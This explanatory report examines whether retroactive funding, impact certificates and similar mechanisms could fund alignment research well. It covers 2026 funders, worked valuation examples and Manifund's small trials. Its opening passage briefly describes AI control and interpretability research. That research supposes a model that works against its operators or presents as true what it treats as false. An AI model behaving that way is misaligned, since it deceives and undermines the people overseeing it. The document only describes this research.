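# Can Market-Like Funding Mechanisms Allocate Money Well to Alignment Research?

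## Why is alignment research hard to fund well?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes government policy, protection against misuse and the training of new researchers. Most of the money comes from a few philanthropic foundations, from AI companies and from governments. For nearly all of it, the funder reads a proposal, decides whether to support it, and pays in advance. Over the past decade or so, economists, programmers and donors have proposed alternatives that borrow from markets, and have tried them mostly on open-source software and general charity.

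Alignment research takes very different forms. Interpretability researchers record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer and look for patterns that correspond to ideas, so that they can check, for instance, whether the model treats a statement as false while presenting it as true. AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its operators and design safeguards that would still work, such as having a second, more trusted model review the code that the first one writes. Theorists look for mathematical guarantees. For example, some study debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and try to find conditions under which the honest side has the advantage.

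### Public goods and free-riding

Economists call something a public good when it benefits people whether or not they paid for it. A published method for detecting deception in AI models is a good example. Any company can use it without leaving less for others, and if it helps prevent a disaster, people who have never heard of it benefit too.

Private buyers pay too little for such goods. Suppose a software tool for inspecting models costs $50,000 to build and would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 research groups. Together the groups would gain $100,000, so the tool is worth building, but no single group would pay $50,000 for a benefit of $1,000. Splitting the bill at $500 each would leave every group better off, but each would do better still by letting the others pay and using the tool anyway, which economists call free-riding. In general, if n people each gain b from a project that costs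 C, the project is worth doing when n × b exceeds C, but a self-interested person acting alone pays for it only if b exceeds C.

Companies that sell AI models pay for a good deal of alignment work because they gain directly when their models follow instructions and because they can keep some methods to themselves. They have less reason to pay for results that help their competitors equally, or for protection against harms that would fall mainly on outsiders.

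Governments have long dealt with free-riding by paying for basic science out of taxes, but with alignment research it is also hard to know what to fund. Much of its value lies in preventing accidents, and nobody can observe how many would have happened without it. A vaccine trial can use a control group to make that comparison, but there is only one history of AI development. Nearer-term evidence is ambiguous too, since a test that finds no deception in a model may mean that the model is honest or that the test is weak. The value can also arrive late. A theorem about debate matters only if someone later builds a system that relies on it, and many theorems never find a use.

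Some alignment research may do harm. Techniques that make a model follow instructions better also make it more useful and profitable, which may speed up the development of the systems that alignment researchers worry about. For this reason, people in the field still argue over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on human ratings that made chatbots practical, did more good than harm. A published list of ways around a model's safeguards helps attackers as well as defenders, and a weak safety test can lead a company to release a system it should have held back.

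### Who pays, as of late 2026

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder by far. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it is on track to pass $1 billion, with $352 million committed in August alone, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Those totals cover more than alignment research, but some of the largest grants are for alignment research. Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million. Grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control.

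Manifund, a platform where people post grant applications publicly, keeps a list of the other large funders in its *AI safety funder bulletin*. The sums are for AI safety as a whole.

| Funder | Source of the money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna, some other donors | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
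| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit's funds | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35M | $30M |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $20M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | Many donors | $6M | $6M |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher than its own figure of $351 million, probably because the bulletin's compilers added up public grants from two funds with a somewhat wider scope. Longview's 2026 figure is extrapolated from the first half of the year. Still, the expected sums total nearly $1.8 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving, so one organisation's judgement strongly influences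 what the field does.

Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's money will go to alignment research. In June 2026 Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, named model safety as one of four areas, alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and effects on young people. He wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across the programme. In August it was still advertising for its first grantmaker in model safety (*Program Officer, AI Model Safety*).

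Governments give less. The largest public effort devoted specifically to alignment research is the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs it with other governments, companies and charities. Its first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that. The institute reported more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so roughly one in thirteen succeeded. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, mentioned a second round, but the institute now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

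AI companies' spending on their own alignment teams is harder to establish because outsiders have to infer it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Companies also fund some outside researchers. OpenAI's fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, offers stipends, model access and technical support, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* puts worldwide funding for AI safety at under 1% of what the leading AI companies raise from investors each year.

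### The money expected from Anthropic

Much more money may be on its way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways part of that wealth could reach charity. Anthropic put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

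At that price, the three channels together hold roughly $250 billion. If 1% of it went to AI safety over time, the total would exceed everything the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

There are good reasons not to count on donations from Anthropic's founders and employees. Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, with timing and recipients undecided. The pledges' value moves with the stock market, and *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had based its estimate on the last private share price only a month earlier. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), and the founders may have to wait until late that year. Donors can also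 put shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that let them give to charities later with no yearly minimum payout. Nobody has earmarked any of the money for alignment research, which will compete with global health, animal welfare and other causes.

In 2022 several charities in the field planned around grants from the Future Fund, the giving arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and lost them when the exchange collapsed in fraud. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) compares those grants with the donations Anthropic employees say they will make, but points out that Anthropic has a real product with real revenue. It raises a more lasting concern about independence, because the donors would own shares in a company whose systems the recipients may have to criticise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies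 and their executives for that reason.

Even with enough money, funders need people to judge grants, and those people are scarce. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint, even though it has cut its procedures so far that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and it approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. This shortage is a large part of the case for mechanisms that spread the judging over more people or delay it until results are in.

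### Four mechanisms and five yardsticks

Retroactive funding pays for work after it is done, based on how valuable it turned out to be. An impact certificate is a tradable share in a project's claim to such a payment, so an investor can fund the project now and collect later. Quadratic funding tops up small donations from a fixed matching pool, using a rule that favours projects with many donors. Donor-reputation scoring gives each donor a numerical donor score that reflects how well their earlier donations turned out, so others can follow donors with good records. The alternatives already in use are expert grants, prizes and regranting, in which chosen individuals get a budget to hand out at their discretion.

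To compare them one needs a standard, and "allocating well" has at least five parts.

The counterfactual value of a payment is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for a project anyway, another donor who pays first only frees some of Coefficient Giving's money for its next choice. This is a serious problem for payment after the fact. One reader of *What happened to impact markets?*, Manifund's account of its own experiments, objected that most of the work impact markets reward would have happened anyway.

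A good funding mechanism also uses knowledge that is scattered among many people. A doctoral student may know that a colleague's promising experiment has stalled because it lacks $5,000, and no foundation will hear of it. Manifund argues that markets can solve allocation problems that central planning cannot. That argument is strongest where buyers soon find out whether they got what they paid for, and in alignment research they often don't. Donors also waste scattered knowledge by herding, which means copying others' earlier choices instead of acting on what they know.

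Resistance to manipulation matters because any rule for handing out money gives people an incentive to game it. People may collude to gain at everyone else's expense. One person may also pose as many people to gain influence, which is called a Sybil attack.

Running a funding mechanism takes administrative work and the time of applicants, evaluators and donors. If each of the roughly 800 applicants to the Alignment Project had spent a 40-hour week on a proposal, they would have spent 32,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work, competing for £27 million. New mechanisms also add complications of their own. Manifund initially expected small trials to prove the worth of impact markets, but concluded that impact markets were not worth the complication at small scale.

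Finally, avoiding harm means not funding projects that are likely to leave the world worse off, even if they might turn out very well.

### Three example projects

Three invented projects make these yardsticks easier to apply. The dollar values stand for the benefit or harm to everyone affected, as if someone could measure it, and the calculations ignore interest.

| Project | Cost | Possible results | Visible after | Expected value before cost |
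|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | $50,000 | 80% chance of $100,000; otherwise nothing | 1 year | $80,000 |
| Theory | $100,000 | 10% chance of $3 million; otherwise nothing | 5 years | $300,000 |
| Risky | $50,000 | 50% chance of $1 million of good; 50% chance of $2 million of harm | 1 year | −$500,000 |

A project's expected value is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The tool project is the inspection tool from the free-riding example, now with a one-in-five chance of failure, and it returns an expected $1.60 per dollar spent. The theory project returns an expected $3 per dollar, although it has a nine-in-ten chance of leaving its funder with nothing to show after five years. The risky project is equally likely to produce a $1 million gain or a $2 million loss, for an expected loss of $500,000 before its $50,000 cost.

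A funder who knew these odds would fund the theory project first and the tool project second, and would reject the risky project at any price. Someone who looked only at results after one year would probably see the tool project as a modest success and the theory project as a $100,000 loss. The risky project would have an even chance of looking like the best purchase of the three, with $1 million of good for $50,000.

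## How can a promise to pay later fund research today?

Retroactive funders don't have to predict which proposals will succeed, but they pay only at the end, and researchers need salaries while they work. Impact certificates bring in investors who pay the researchers up front.

### From the announcement to the payout

The tool project from the previous section costs $50,000 and has an 80% chance of producing, a year later, something worth $100,000. Suppose a foundation acts as the retroactive funder and pays full value for whatever succeeds.

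The foundation starts by announcing that in a year it will look at finished tools for inspecting AI models and pay what each has turned out to be worth. No one is paid yet, and the foundation has risked only its reputation.

A research team then offers 1,000 impact certificates at $50 each, every one a claim to a thousandth of whatever the foundation later pays. If investors buy them all, the team gets $50,000 and the investors take on the risk that the tool fails. Without the sale, the team would carry that risk itself, so retroactive funding on its own suits people who have savings or an employer, or who have already done the work.

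The team now works for a year. If the tool fails, the team has still been paid, the investors lose their whole stake and the foundation pays nothing. If it succeeds, the foundation has to decide what the tool is worth, and could set the value too low or too high. At a valuation of $40,000, the investors would lose $10,000 of their stake, and at $200,000, the foundation would overpay by $100,000.

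If the foundation gets it right, it pays $100 for each certificate. Averaged over success and failure, investors can expect $80 for every $50 they put in, a return of 60%.

Certificate holders don't have to wait for the payout. If a prototype works after six months and people think success is 95% likely, a holder might sell at $85 to someone who will accept a smaller, safer profit. After buying certificates, the foundation can keep them or resell them to another funder. Hypercerts, a project building a standard format for such certificates, compares this arrangement to borrowing against a future payment. Unlike a borrower, though, the team owes nothing if the work fails.

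### The 2015 Impact Purchase

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed that anyone who does something good could issue a certificate for it, and that donors could treat buying the certificate as equivalent to doing the deed. He and Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, then tried it. Christiano and Grace, in *$10k of Experimental EA Funding*, offered to spend $10,000 during 2015 on finished projects, in ten rounds of $1,000. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.)

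Sellers named the lowest price for which they would undo the good their project had done, and could sell up to half of it. The buyers paid for results, so a donated lottery ticket would have been worth nothing if it lost. Ben Kuhn, who sold half of a blog post, explained that the seller's minimum decided whether a sale happened but not the price, so sellers gained nothing by exaggerating.

| Round | Project | Share bought | Paid | Price for the whole | Estimated value |
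|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kuhn's review of research on donation matching | 50% | $600 | $1,200 | $600 |
| 1 | Organising parties for readers of an online Harry Potter novel | 3% | $400 | $13,300 | $5,000 |
| 2 | Founding an effective altruism group in Melbourne | 1/70 | $1,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

Each project's estimated value is the amount of donations it would prompt, in dollars. For Kuhn's post, according to *Impact purchase first round results* (2015), the organisers guessed that donors moved $500,000 a year through matching drives, and that a complete understanding of matching would improve those drives by $6,000 a year. They credited the post with a thirtieth of that understanding and counted three years of benefit, which gives $600. They used the estimates only to compare projects with one another, so the $1,200 they paid for the post did not need to match its $600 estimate.

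The organisers had to make bolder guesses to value the Melbourne project. They valued the city's effective altruism community at about $100,000 a year for at least five years, then gave the formal group a tenth of the credit, based on what *Impact Purchase*, the report on the second round, calls "a vague intuitive feeling". In the third round they paid $1,700 for another seventieth of the project, implying a total value of $119,000, while a different buyer bought 0.4% at a price that implied a total of $50,000.

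They declined to evaluate mentoring, teaching at a summer programme, and arranging translations of papers, because they could not separate one person's contribution from others' or could not judge the work's value at all.

Dividing credit is a problem in theory too. Christiano described two people who can each put one unit of effort into a joint project, where the value is the square of the total effort. Together they produce 4, and either one alone produces 1, so each adds 3 to what the other would have achieved. Paying each of them 3 would cost 6 for a project worth 4. If each could create 2.5 elsewhere, those payments would also draw them away from work worth 5 in total. He proposed paying the group for the whole project and letting its members negotiate the split.

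Nobody sold alignment research in these rounds, and a blog post about donations is much easier to value than a theorem about debate. The experiment also had no investors, whom Manifund added years later. Christiano and Grace bought finished work, and expected much of the money to go to things that would have happened anyway. Christiano doubted that mainstream investors would ever be much use. He argued that by the time a certificate is simple enough for them to understand, a philanthropist could buy it directly.

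### Optimism's proposal

In July 2021 a larger sponsor, Optimism, took up the idea. Optimism is a company that processes transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum more cheaply than the network itself. Its *Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, which includes a section by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, notes that people fund start-ups because they hope for an exit, meaning a sale or stock-market listing that pays them back. Free software has no exit, so Optimism proposed to create one.

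Buterin's premise was that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". He proposed a body called the Results Oracle, which would reward projects that had already proved their worth. In an early version, 20 to 50 experienced contributors might make the decisions. The reward could go to one person or organisation, to several contributors in fixed proportions, or to whoever held the project's tokens, which serve the same purpose as impact certificates.

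Buterin suggested that the funder set a price floor for tokens. If the funder values a project at $100,000 and there are 1,000 tokens, it makes a standing offer to buy any token at $100. If the project later proves more useful, the funder can raise the offer to $150, which benefits anyone who still holds tokens. That would suit alignment research, where a result may look minor for years before someone builds on it. The funder still has to decide who deserves the money, because two groups can issue competing tokens for the same project.

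Optimism pledged its profits from ordering transactions before it had any. According to a statement quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Optimism*, the organisers always intended investors to buy tokens in projects that needed money early. Optimism's first round split $1 million among 58 projects later in 2021, and other cryptocurrency networks have since copied the model. Yet Owocki (2026), in *Retroactive Funding*, still lists the timing of payments among its unsolved problems.

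### What investors would pay

If a project has probability p of earning a payment V after t years, and investors want a yearly return of r, the most they will pay today for all its certificates is

p × V ÷ (1 + r)^t

The tool project has an expected payment of $80,000 after one year. Investors who want a 20% annual return will pay $80,000 ÷ 1.2, or about $66,700, for it. The theory project has a one-in-ten chance of earning $3 million after five years, which is an expected payment of $300,000. The same investors will pay $300,000 ÷ 1.2⁵, or about $120,600, for it. Both sums exceed the projects' costs.

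| Project | Cost | Investors want 20% | Investors want 30% | Investors want 20%, and the funder has a 10% chance each year of dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | $50,000 | $66,700 | $61,500 | $60,000 |
| Theory | $100,000 | $120,600 | $80,800 | $71,200 |

If investors require a 30% return, the theory project cannot raise its $100,000, even though its expected value per dollar is nearly twice the tool project's. The theory project can offer a return of just under 25% at most, while the tool project could raise its money even if investors required 60%. A 30% return is a lot to ask, but investors in the theory project have a 90% chance of losing everything and may find no buyer for five years.

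The funder cannot solve this by paying a little more, because it would have to promise about $3.7 million for a theorem worth $3 million to satisfy investors who want a 30% return. Investors would, however, pay a lot for the risky project, because nobody can make them pay for the harm it may do.

A buyer willing to accept a lower return could help by buying the certificates from the original investors partway through. Suppose the theorists have a one-in-four chance of publishing a proof within two years, and a published proof has a 40% chance of proving valuable by year five. A foundation that accepted a 5% annual return would pay up to $1.04 million for all the certificates once the proof appeared. The original investors could then pay about $153,000 at the start, even if they required a 30% annual return. But the foundation would have to judge in year two whether a proof is likely to matter,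 so it would again be relying on prediction.

### Will the funder still pay?

Those prices assume that the funder will keep its promise. If investors see a 10% chance each year that the funder will close, lose its money or change its priorities, they multiply the expected payment by 0.9 for every year they wait, which leaves only 59% of it after five years. The last column of the table shows that the tool project still attracts enough money at that risk, but the theory project falls well short. If investors want a 20% return, the highest yearly risk at which the theory project can still raise enough money is a little under 4%, compared with 25% for the tool project.

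Such large doubts are reasonable. In *Impact Markets* (2022), Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs his own grants programme, named Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the FTX Future Fund as the kind of very large organisation that could promise to buy every good project. The Future Fund collapsed later that year. He warned that even a funder with plenty of money may appoint a more cautious chief executive or pull out of a field, and that the employee who sets the payments may get credit for keeping costs down.

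A retroactive funder of public goods also has an unusual temptation to break its promise. A technology company must buy a start-up to own its product, but once theorists have published a proof, the foundation benefits from it whether or not it pays. If it doesn't pay, it free-rides on the investors. Its main reason to pay is so that people will believe its next promise. Kuhn made a similar point about his blog post, arguing that Christiano and Grace were really buying an incentive for him to do more of the same. If they stopped at the end of the year and nobody replaced them, he wrote, the incentive would disappear.

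The funder can make its promise firmer by putting the money in an account it cannot withdraw from. But if the amount is fixed, investors may spend more on certificates than the funder will pay out. In one of Alexander's examples, the funder commits $1 million and investors then buy $10 million of certificates, so on average they get back a tenth of what they spent. The funder could cap sales at $1 million, which would protect investors but leave some good projects without enough money. Having many independent funders would be better because losing one would matter less. That would be hard to arrange for alignment research, which depends heavily on Coefficient Giving.

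### Choices that the designers have to make

A funder who pays $100,000 for a tool worth $100,000 gains nothing by its own estimate, because all the surplus goes to the team and its investors. If investors want a 20% return, the funder would need to pay only $75,000 for a successful tool and about $2.5 million for a successful theory project.

Alexander was torn over whether to pay full value for good projects. High payments encourage people to start them. But he mentioned an AI safety researcher who earned an ordinary six-figure salary and whom big foundations might consider worth $10 million a year. Paying full value could raise the cost of that researcher more than tenfold with no change in output.

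Keeping founders from getting rich can pass the profit to whoever buys first. If everybody knows that a $1 million project will earn $5 million, and its organisers sell certificates at cost, the quickest buyers can resell them at nearly five times the price without having done anything useful. Investors could instead compete by bidding for smaller shares. If one offers $1 million for 25% of the project and another offers the same sum for 21%, the second wins and collects $1.05 million if the project succeeds, a modest profit. The founders keep the remaining 79% as a mark of credit, and funders agree not to buy it. Alexander called the idea a hack and said he hated all the options he had found.

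Paying for finished work that needed no outside money achieves little unless it encourages something later. Alexander listed this as a drawback of starting a market by having a new funder award prizes until investors come to expect them. Certificates help when an investor supplied money that the project could not have found elsewhere. The retroactive funder could ask for evidence of that, such as a rejected grant application, but this would bring back some of the paperwork and judgement that the mechanism is supposed to save.

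Alexander favoured many small certificates, with investors paying only if all of them sell, so that nobody ends up owning part of an underfunded project. But if a project later expands by selling more of the same certificates, early investors can lose money on a good plan. For example, an investor could put $1 million into a plan that creates $5 million of value, then see others put $9 million into a useless extension. The first investor would own a tenth of the certificates and receive $500,000, half of what they invested. Separate certificates for the expansion would prevent this, but Alexander noted that they would make the market more complicated.

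Buyers might claim full credit for a project or only credit for funding it. Alexander thought credit for funding was easier to accept, because a scientist cannot sell a reputation for brilliance, and people would resent a billionaire who claimed to have built a village's water pump.

A funder can promise a fixed price, such as $1,000 per life saved, which lets investors work out what they stand to earn but encourages people to optimize for the metric. For alignment research, Alexander sketched a looser scheme that would pay $500,000 for an important insight comparable to earlier named examples and $100,000 for a minor one. A funder could also publish what it would have paid for a list of past projects.

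A lawyer Alexander consulted considered impact certificates unregistered securities. In the United States, sellers could offer them only to accredited investors, which he described as roughly people earning over $200,000 a year. That would exclude many of the doctoral students and junior researchers who know which alignment projects are promising. The lawyer also said that buyers could not deduct the cost from their taxes. No legal precedent settled whether a tax-exempt charity may make large payments to profit-seeking investors.

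Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen now thinks that ordinary companies could do much of what impact markets were meant to do. In *What happened to impact markets?* he suggests that founders of charitable projects set up companies, which can sell shares to non-profit investors and services to non-profit customers under settled law. But many AI safety organisations are already charities and would have to restructure.

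### Could such markets be thousands of times better than grants?

Dawn Drescher, who co-founded a platform for impact certificates, estimated that impact markets may be 60 to 11,000 times as efficient as grants paid in advance, with a median of 500. Such estimates multiply several factors together. In one of Drescher's lists, the funder saves a factor of five to ten by not paying for failures, and a factor of two because its staff spend less time on evaluation. Investing the money for longer adds a factor of about 1.5, and keeping reserves in impact certificates instead of ordinary investments adds a factor of up to 20. Those four factors alone multiply to between 15 and 600. A broader version also counts new money from profit-seeking investors and their knowledge of more places and communities.

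Paying only for successes saves a funder little, because investors need those payments to cover the failures too. Suppose ten theory projects cost $1 million in total and one succeeds. Investors who require a 20% annual return over five years would need about $2.5 million for that success. A foundation earning 5% a year would have to set aside about $1.95 million today to pay them. If it could pick projects as well as the investors, it could fund all ten directly for $1 million, so the market would be about half as efficient as grants.

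The comparison changes if investors choose projects better than the funder does. Alexander imagined a funder whose $1 million projects succeed one time in four, so that it spends $4 million per success. An investor in his example is right half the time and spends $2 million. Both are better off if the funder buys a success from the investor at any price between those amounts. In the theory project's case, investors twice as good as the funder at choosing would only just make up for the cost of waiting. For the market to be 60 times as efficient, they would have to be about 117 times as good, which is possible only if fewer than one in a hundred of the funder's grants succeeded.

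Money from investors is a benefit when it would otherwise have gone into ordinary shares, but they will invest it only if they expect retroactive funders to repay them with a profit. Drescher has acknowledged that multiplying so many factors is likely to produce an overestimate.

Saving staff time may be the strongest argument for paying for alignment research after it is done, because few people can judge the work and a lot of money is waiting to be spent. But the argument holds only if someone can judge a finished project much faster than a proposal. In 2015, Christiano and Grace struggled to evaluate even blog posts and parties quickly enough to justify the small sums they were spending, though they hoped that practice and a stock of earlier valuations would make them faster.

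## What happened when impact certificates were tried?

Much of the evidence on selling impact certificates to outside investors comes from Manifund. It grew out of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Manifund's founders built the first version of its site in under two weeks so that Scott Alexander could try the idea. Its three main rounds were all small.

| Round | Projects | Money invested | Investors | Prizes paid | Alignment research |
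|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | 18 | $33,220 | Accredited investors | About $31,000 | None |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | 12 won prizes | No published total | Few | $16,000 | None |
| ACX Grants impact market, 2024 | 12 | About $50,000 | Anyone, including 24 people with $500 each of a donor's money | No record of any | Little or none |

### Forecasting projects, 2023

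Alexander wanted to use certificates in ACX Grants, his grants programme named after his blog, Astral Codex Ten. For a cheaper first attempt, he chose forecasting, a subject he felt able to judge, and said he would spend between $20,000 and $40,000 on finished projects. After six months, he and four other judges each valued every project, and he offered the median valuation for all of a project's certificates.

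Only one of the 18 projects made money by the judges' figures, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*. That project was a class on rationality and effective altruism, for which a teacher at the University of Maryland had expected about ten students, and 60 came. One investor had bought all of the project's certificates for $300 and received $7,500. The teacher had kept no certificates, so he received none of that money.

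Alexander and Austin Chen then raised their offers for two other projects they liked, a student forecasting tournament and a tool for calculating how much to bet. This cost another $10,000 and brought the number of profitable projects to three. Chen had invested in the betting tool, judged it and helped pay for it. Alexander allowed this, partly because it was a test and partly because Chen was still giving away more than he received.

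Investors as a group lost money. They put in $33,220, and the payments totaled $31,125, but some of that went to founders who had kept certificates. Two founders alone received $4,324, so investors got back at most about $26,800, a loss of at least 19%. Excluding the class, the loss was at least 41%.

The largest investment, $8,000, went to a project that subsidised betting on Polymarket, a real-money prediction site. The project did what it promised, but the judges could not see what it added to the betting already happening there. Alexander and Chen disagreed with the investors' choices overall, which Alexander called "pretty damning" because the investors were supposed to find projects that he would value. Chen commented on Astral Codex Ten that a relative of the project's founder had supplied $7,400 of the $8,000, making the investment more like a founder's own stake than an outsider's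 judgement.

Investors also passed over the Base Rate Times, a news site built around prediction-market odds. Its founder had set its value at $20,000, and nobody would buy at that price. He built it with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. Before the raised offers, that would have made it the second most valuable project in the round. Alexander thought an ordinary grant would have worked better, because the founder could have asked for just his costs. But since he built the site anyway, a grant might have changed little.

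Two projects were hard to judge for reasons that would also apply to alignment research. One was an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Four judges recommended fairly small sums. The fifth, Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, recommended $50,000 because he saw a 5–10% chance that the work would turn out to be worth more than $1 million. The median recommendation was $1,000. The project was unfinished, so the judges had to predict its future, which paying afterwards was supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander let the holders choose between $1,000 immediately and a payment of between nothing and $10,000 once the project's outcome was known. If a panel judged the theory project from the earlier examples after one year, taking the median would hide a single optimistic estimate in the same way.

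The other was the class. Alexander reasoned that if it ran for three years and 5% of the students became committed to the movement, that would make nine people, about half of whom would have joined anyway. Of the remaining four, one might pledge a tenth of a lifetime's income to charity and another might have a useful career, each worth perhaps $100,000. That would put the value of the class at $100,000 or more, but most judges settled on $5,000 to $10,000. One reader thought it close to parody that a panel of rationalists had rated a class in rationalism so highly without seeing any final outcome. Alexander replied that 60 students for a year far exceeded his expectations and that a short trial could not wait to see how their careers turned out.

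Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, and Chen gave it 6. Nobody found a loophole, although with so little money at stake few people had reason to look for one. Alexander thought the market was in many ways fake, because it had a single buyer, a fixed selling date and a cap on payments. With a single buyer, investors profit by guessing what the judges will like. Their losses therefore show that they guessed badly, but not whether a grantmaker would have chosen better projects. After the trial, Chen thought early-stage projects might do better with an organisation that selects them carefully than with a competitive market.

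### The Manifold Community Fund and the essay contests

Manifund next offered about $10,000 a month, for three months, to projects that would benefit Manifold's users. It hoped monthly valuations would give founders and investors quicker feedback. According to Manifund, founders found the judges' comments useful, but nobody accepted an offer until the last month. Each offer covered only the work done so far, and holders expected their certificates to be worth more later. Fewer of Manifold's staff took part in judging each month, and the final valuations came a month late.

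Manifund also added an automated trader, a program that always quotes a price at which people can buy or sell. It increased trading, but prices stayed too high because people who thought a project was overpriced could not bet against it unless they already owned some of it.

Manifund paid $16,000 to 12 projects. It did not publish the total invested or investors' gains or losses, but it reported few investors throughout. The best projects had raised no money in advance, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. That conclusion is reasonable for small software projects that people can build in their spare time, but not for research that needs money up front.

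Two essay contests attracted even less interest. In 2023 Coefficient Giving offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on AI, and Manifund invited contestants to sell shares in their possible winnings. Only five essays got certificates, and none of them won. Manifund had started too late to arrange an official partnership, and rated this attempt 2 out of 10. It was an official partner in a $6,000 contest run by the newsletter ChinaTalk, but no investors came, and the certificates confused the entrants. Investors did not come forward even when the prize money was certain, and essay writers had little need of them because the work was finished before anyone could invest.

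### The 2024 ACX Grants impact market

For the next ACX Grants round, Alexander and Manifund changed several rules. Anyone could now invest, but investors would receive their returns as credit they could only give to charity. The organisers also listed five possible buyers instead of one: the ACX Grants round after that, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks such as those from advanced AI), and two related funds for animal welfare and for the effective altruism movement.

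Alexander first picked about 34 of 351 proposals for ordinary grants totaling about $1.35 million. About 140 of the rejected applicants qualified for the market and wanted to join, but only 44 had completed the paperwork when it opened in March 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten. The market later grew to more than 50 projects. Investors bought enough certificates for 12 projects to go ahead. They paid about $50,000, at prices that valued the 12 projects at about $200,000 in total, so the founders kept roughly three-quarters of any future prizes.

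A third of the $50,000 came from volunteers investing a donor's money. Halfway through, Manifund had too few investors, so it gave 24 volunteers $500 each from the donor, who then added $5,000 for one volunteer whose comments had impressed him. Manifund considered this part a great success because the volunteers wrote thoughtful comments and gave founders detailed feedback. But some volunteers found the auctions and valuations extremely confusing, and some strongly disliked being encouraged to seek a profit.

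Alignment research was an obvious candidate for this market because investors who knew the field better than Alexander could have picked out the good proposals. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had passed over several because he could not fully evaluate them. But little if any of the money went to alignment research. Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding* lists nine projects that did, including a book on education, a charity that sues factory farms and a plan to generate electricity with a hybrid car. Manifund names a tenth, a public online Turing test, in which people try to tell AI models from humans.

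Of these ten, the Turing test comes closest to alignment research, and Chen liked it partly because research on AI's ability to deceive will matter more. Money also went to the group AI Safety Tokyo and to giving out copies of a Harry Potter novel that has drawn people into the field, but both count as field-building. In Manifund's *Animal welfare* listing, a set of educational videos is also categorized as technical AI safety, though only one of the three episodes was to cover AI risk. Even if both remaining projects were alignment research, they would be only two of the 12.

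### Did the 2024 funders pay?

The five funders had not made a firm promise. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* (2024) describes the philanthropic funders only as having "expressed interest" in awarding prizes. In the launch announcement, Manifund said a funder would pay what it would have granted in advance, divided by the chance of success. For example, if the Long-Term Future Fund would have given $20,000 to a conference with an even chance of going well, it would pay $40,000 once the conference had gone well.

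A reader found a case that the rule did not settle. Suppose a project costs $10 and the funder sees only a 1% chance that it will produce $100 of value. The funder expects $1 of value and would refuse a grant. An investor who knows better pays for the project, and it succeeds. The rule gives no usable answer, because the funder would have granted nothing in advance. Manifund replied that the funder should pay $100, but that each funder might handle such cases differently. The reader worried that investors would count on one method and then face a less generous one. The gap is serious because the main reason to have investors is that they may spot good projects the funder would turn down.

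Manifund had told investors to expect prizes after a year. In mid-2025, Alexander was still asking readers how to judge the projects, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*. He called the promised standard "meaningless/underspecified" because the judges would know how each project had turned out. He considered asking evaluators how much they thought each outcome was worth, or disguising finished projects as new proposals to see how much evaluators would grant them, but he had trouble imagining how the second would work.

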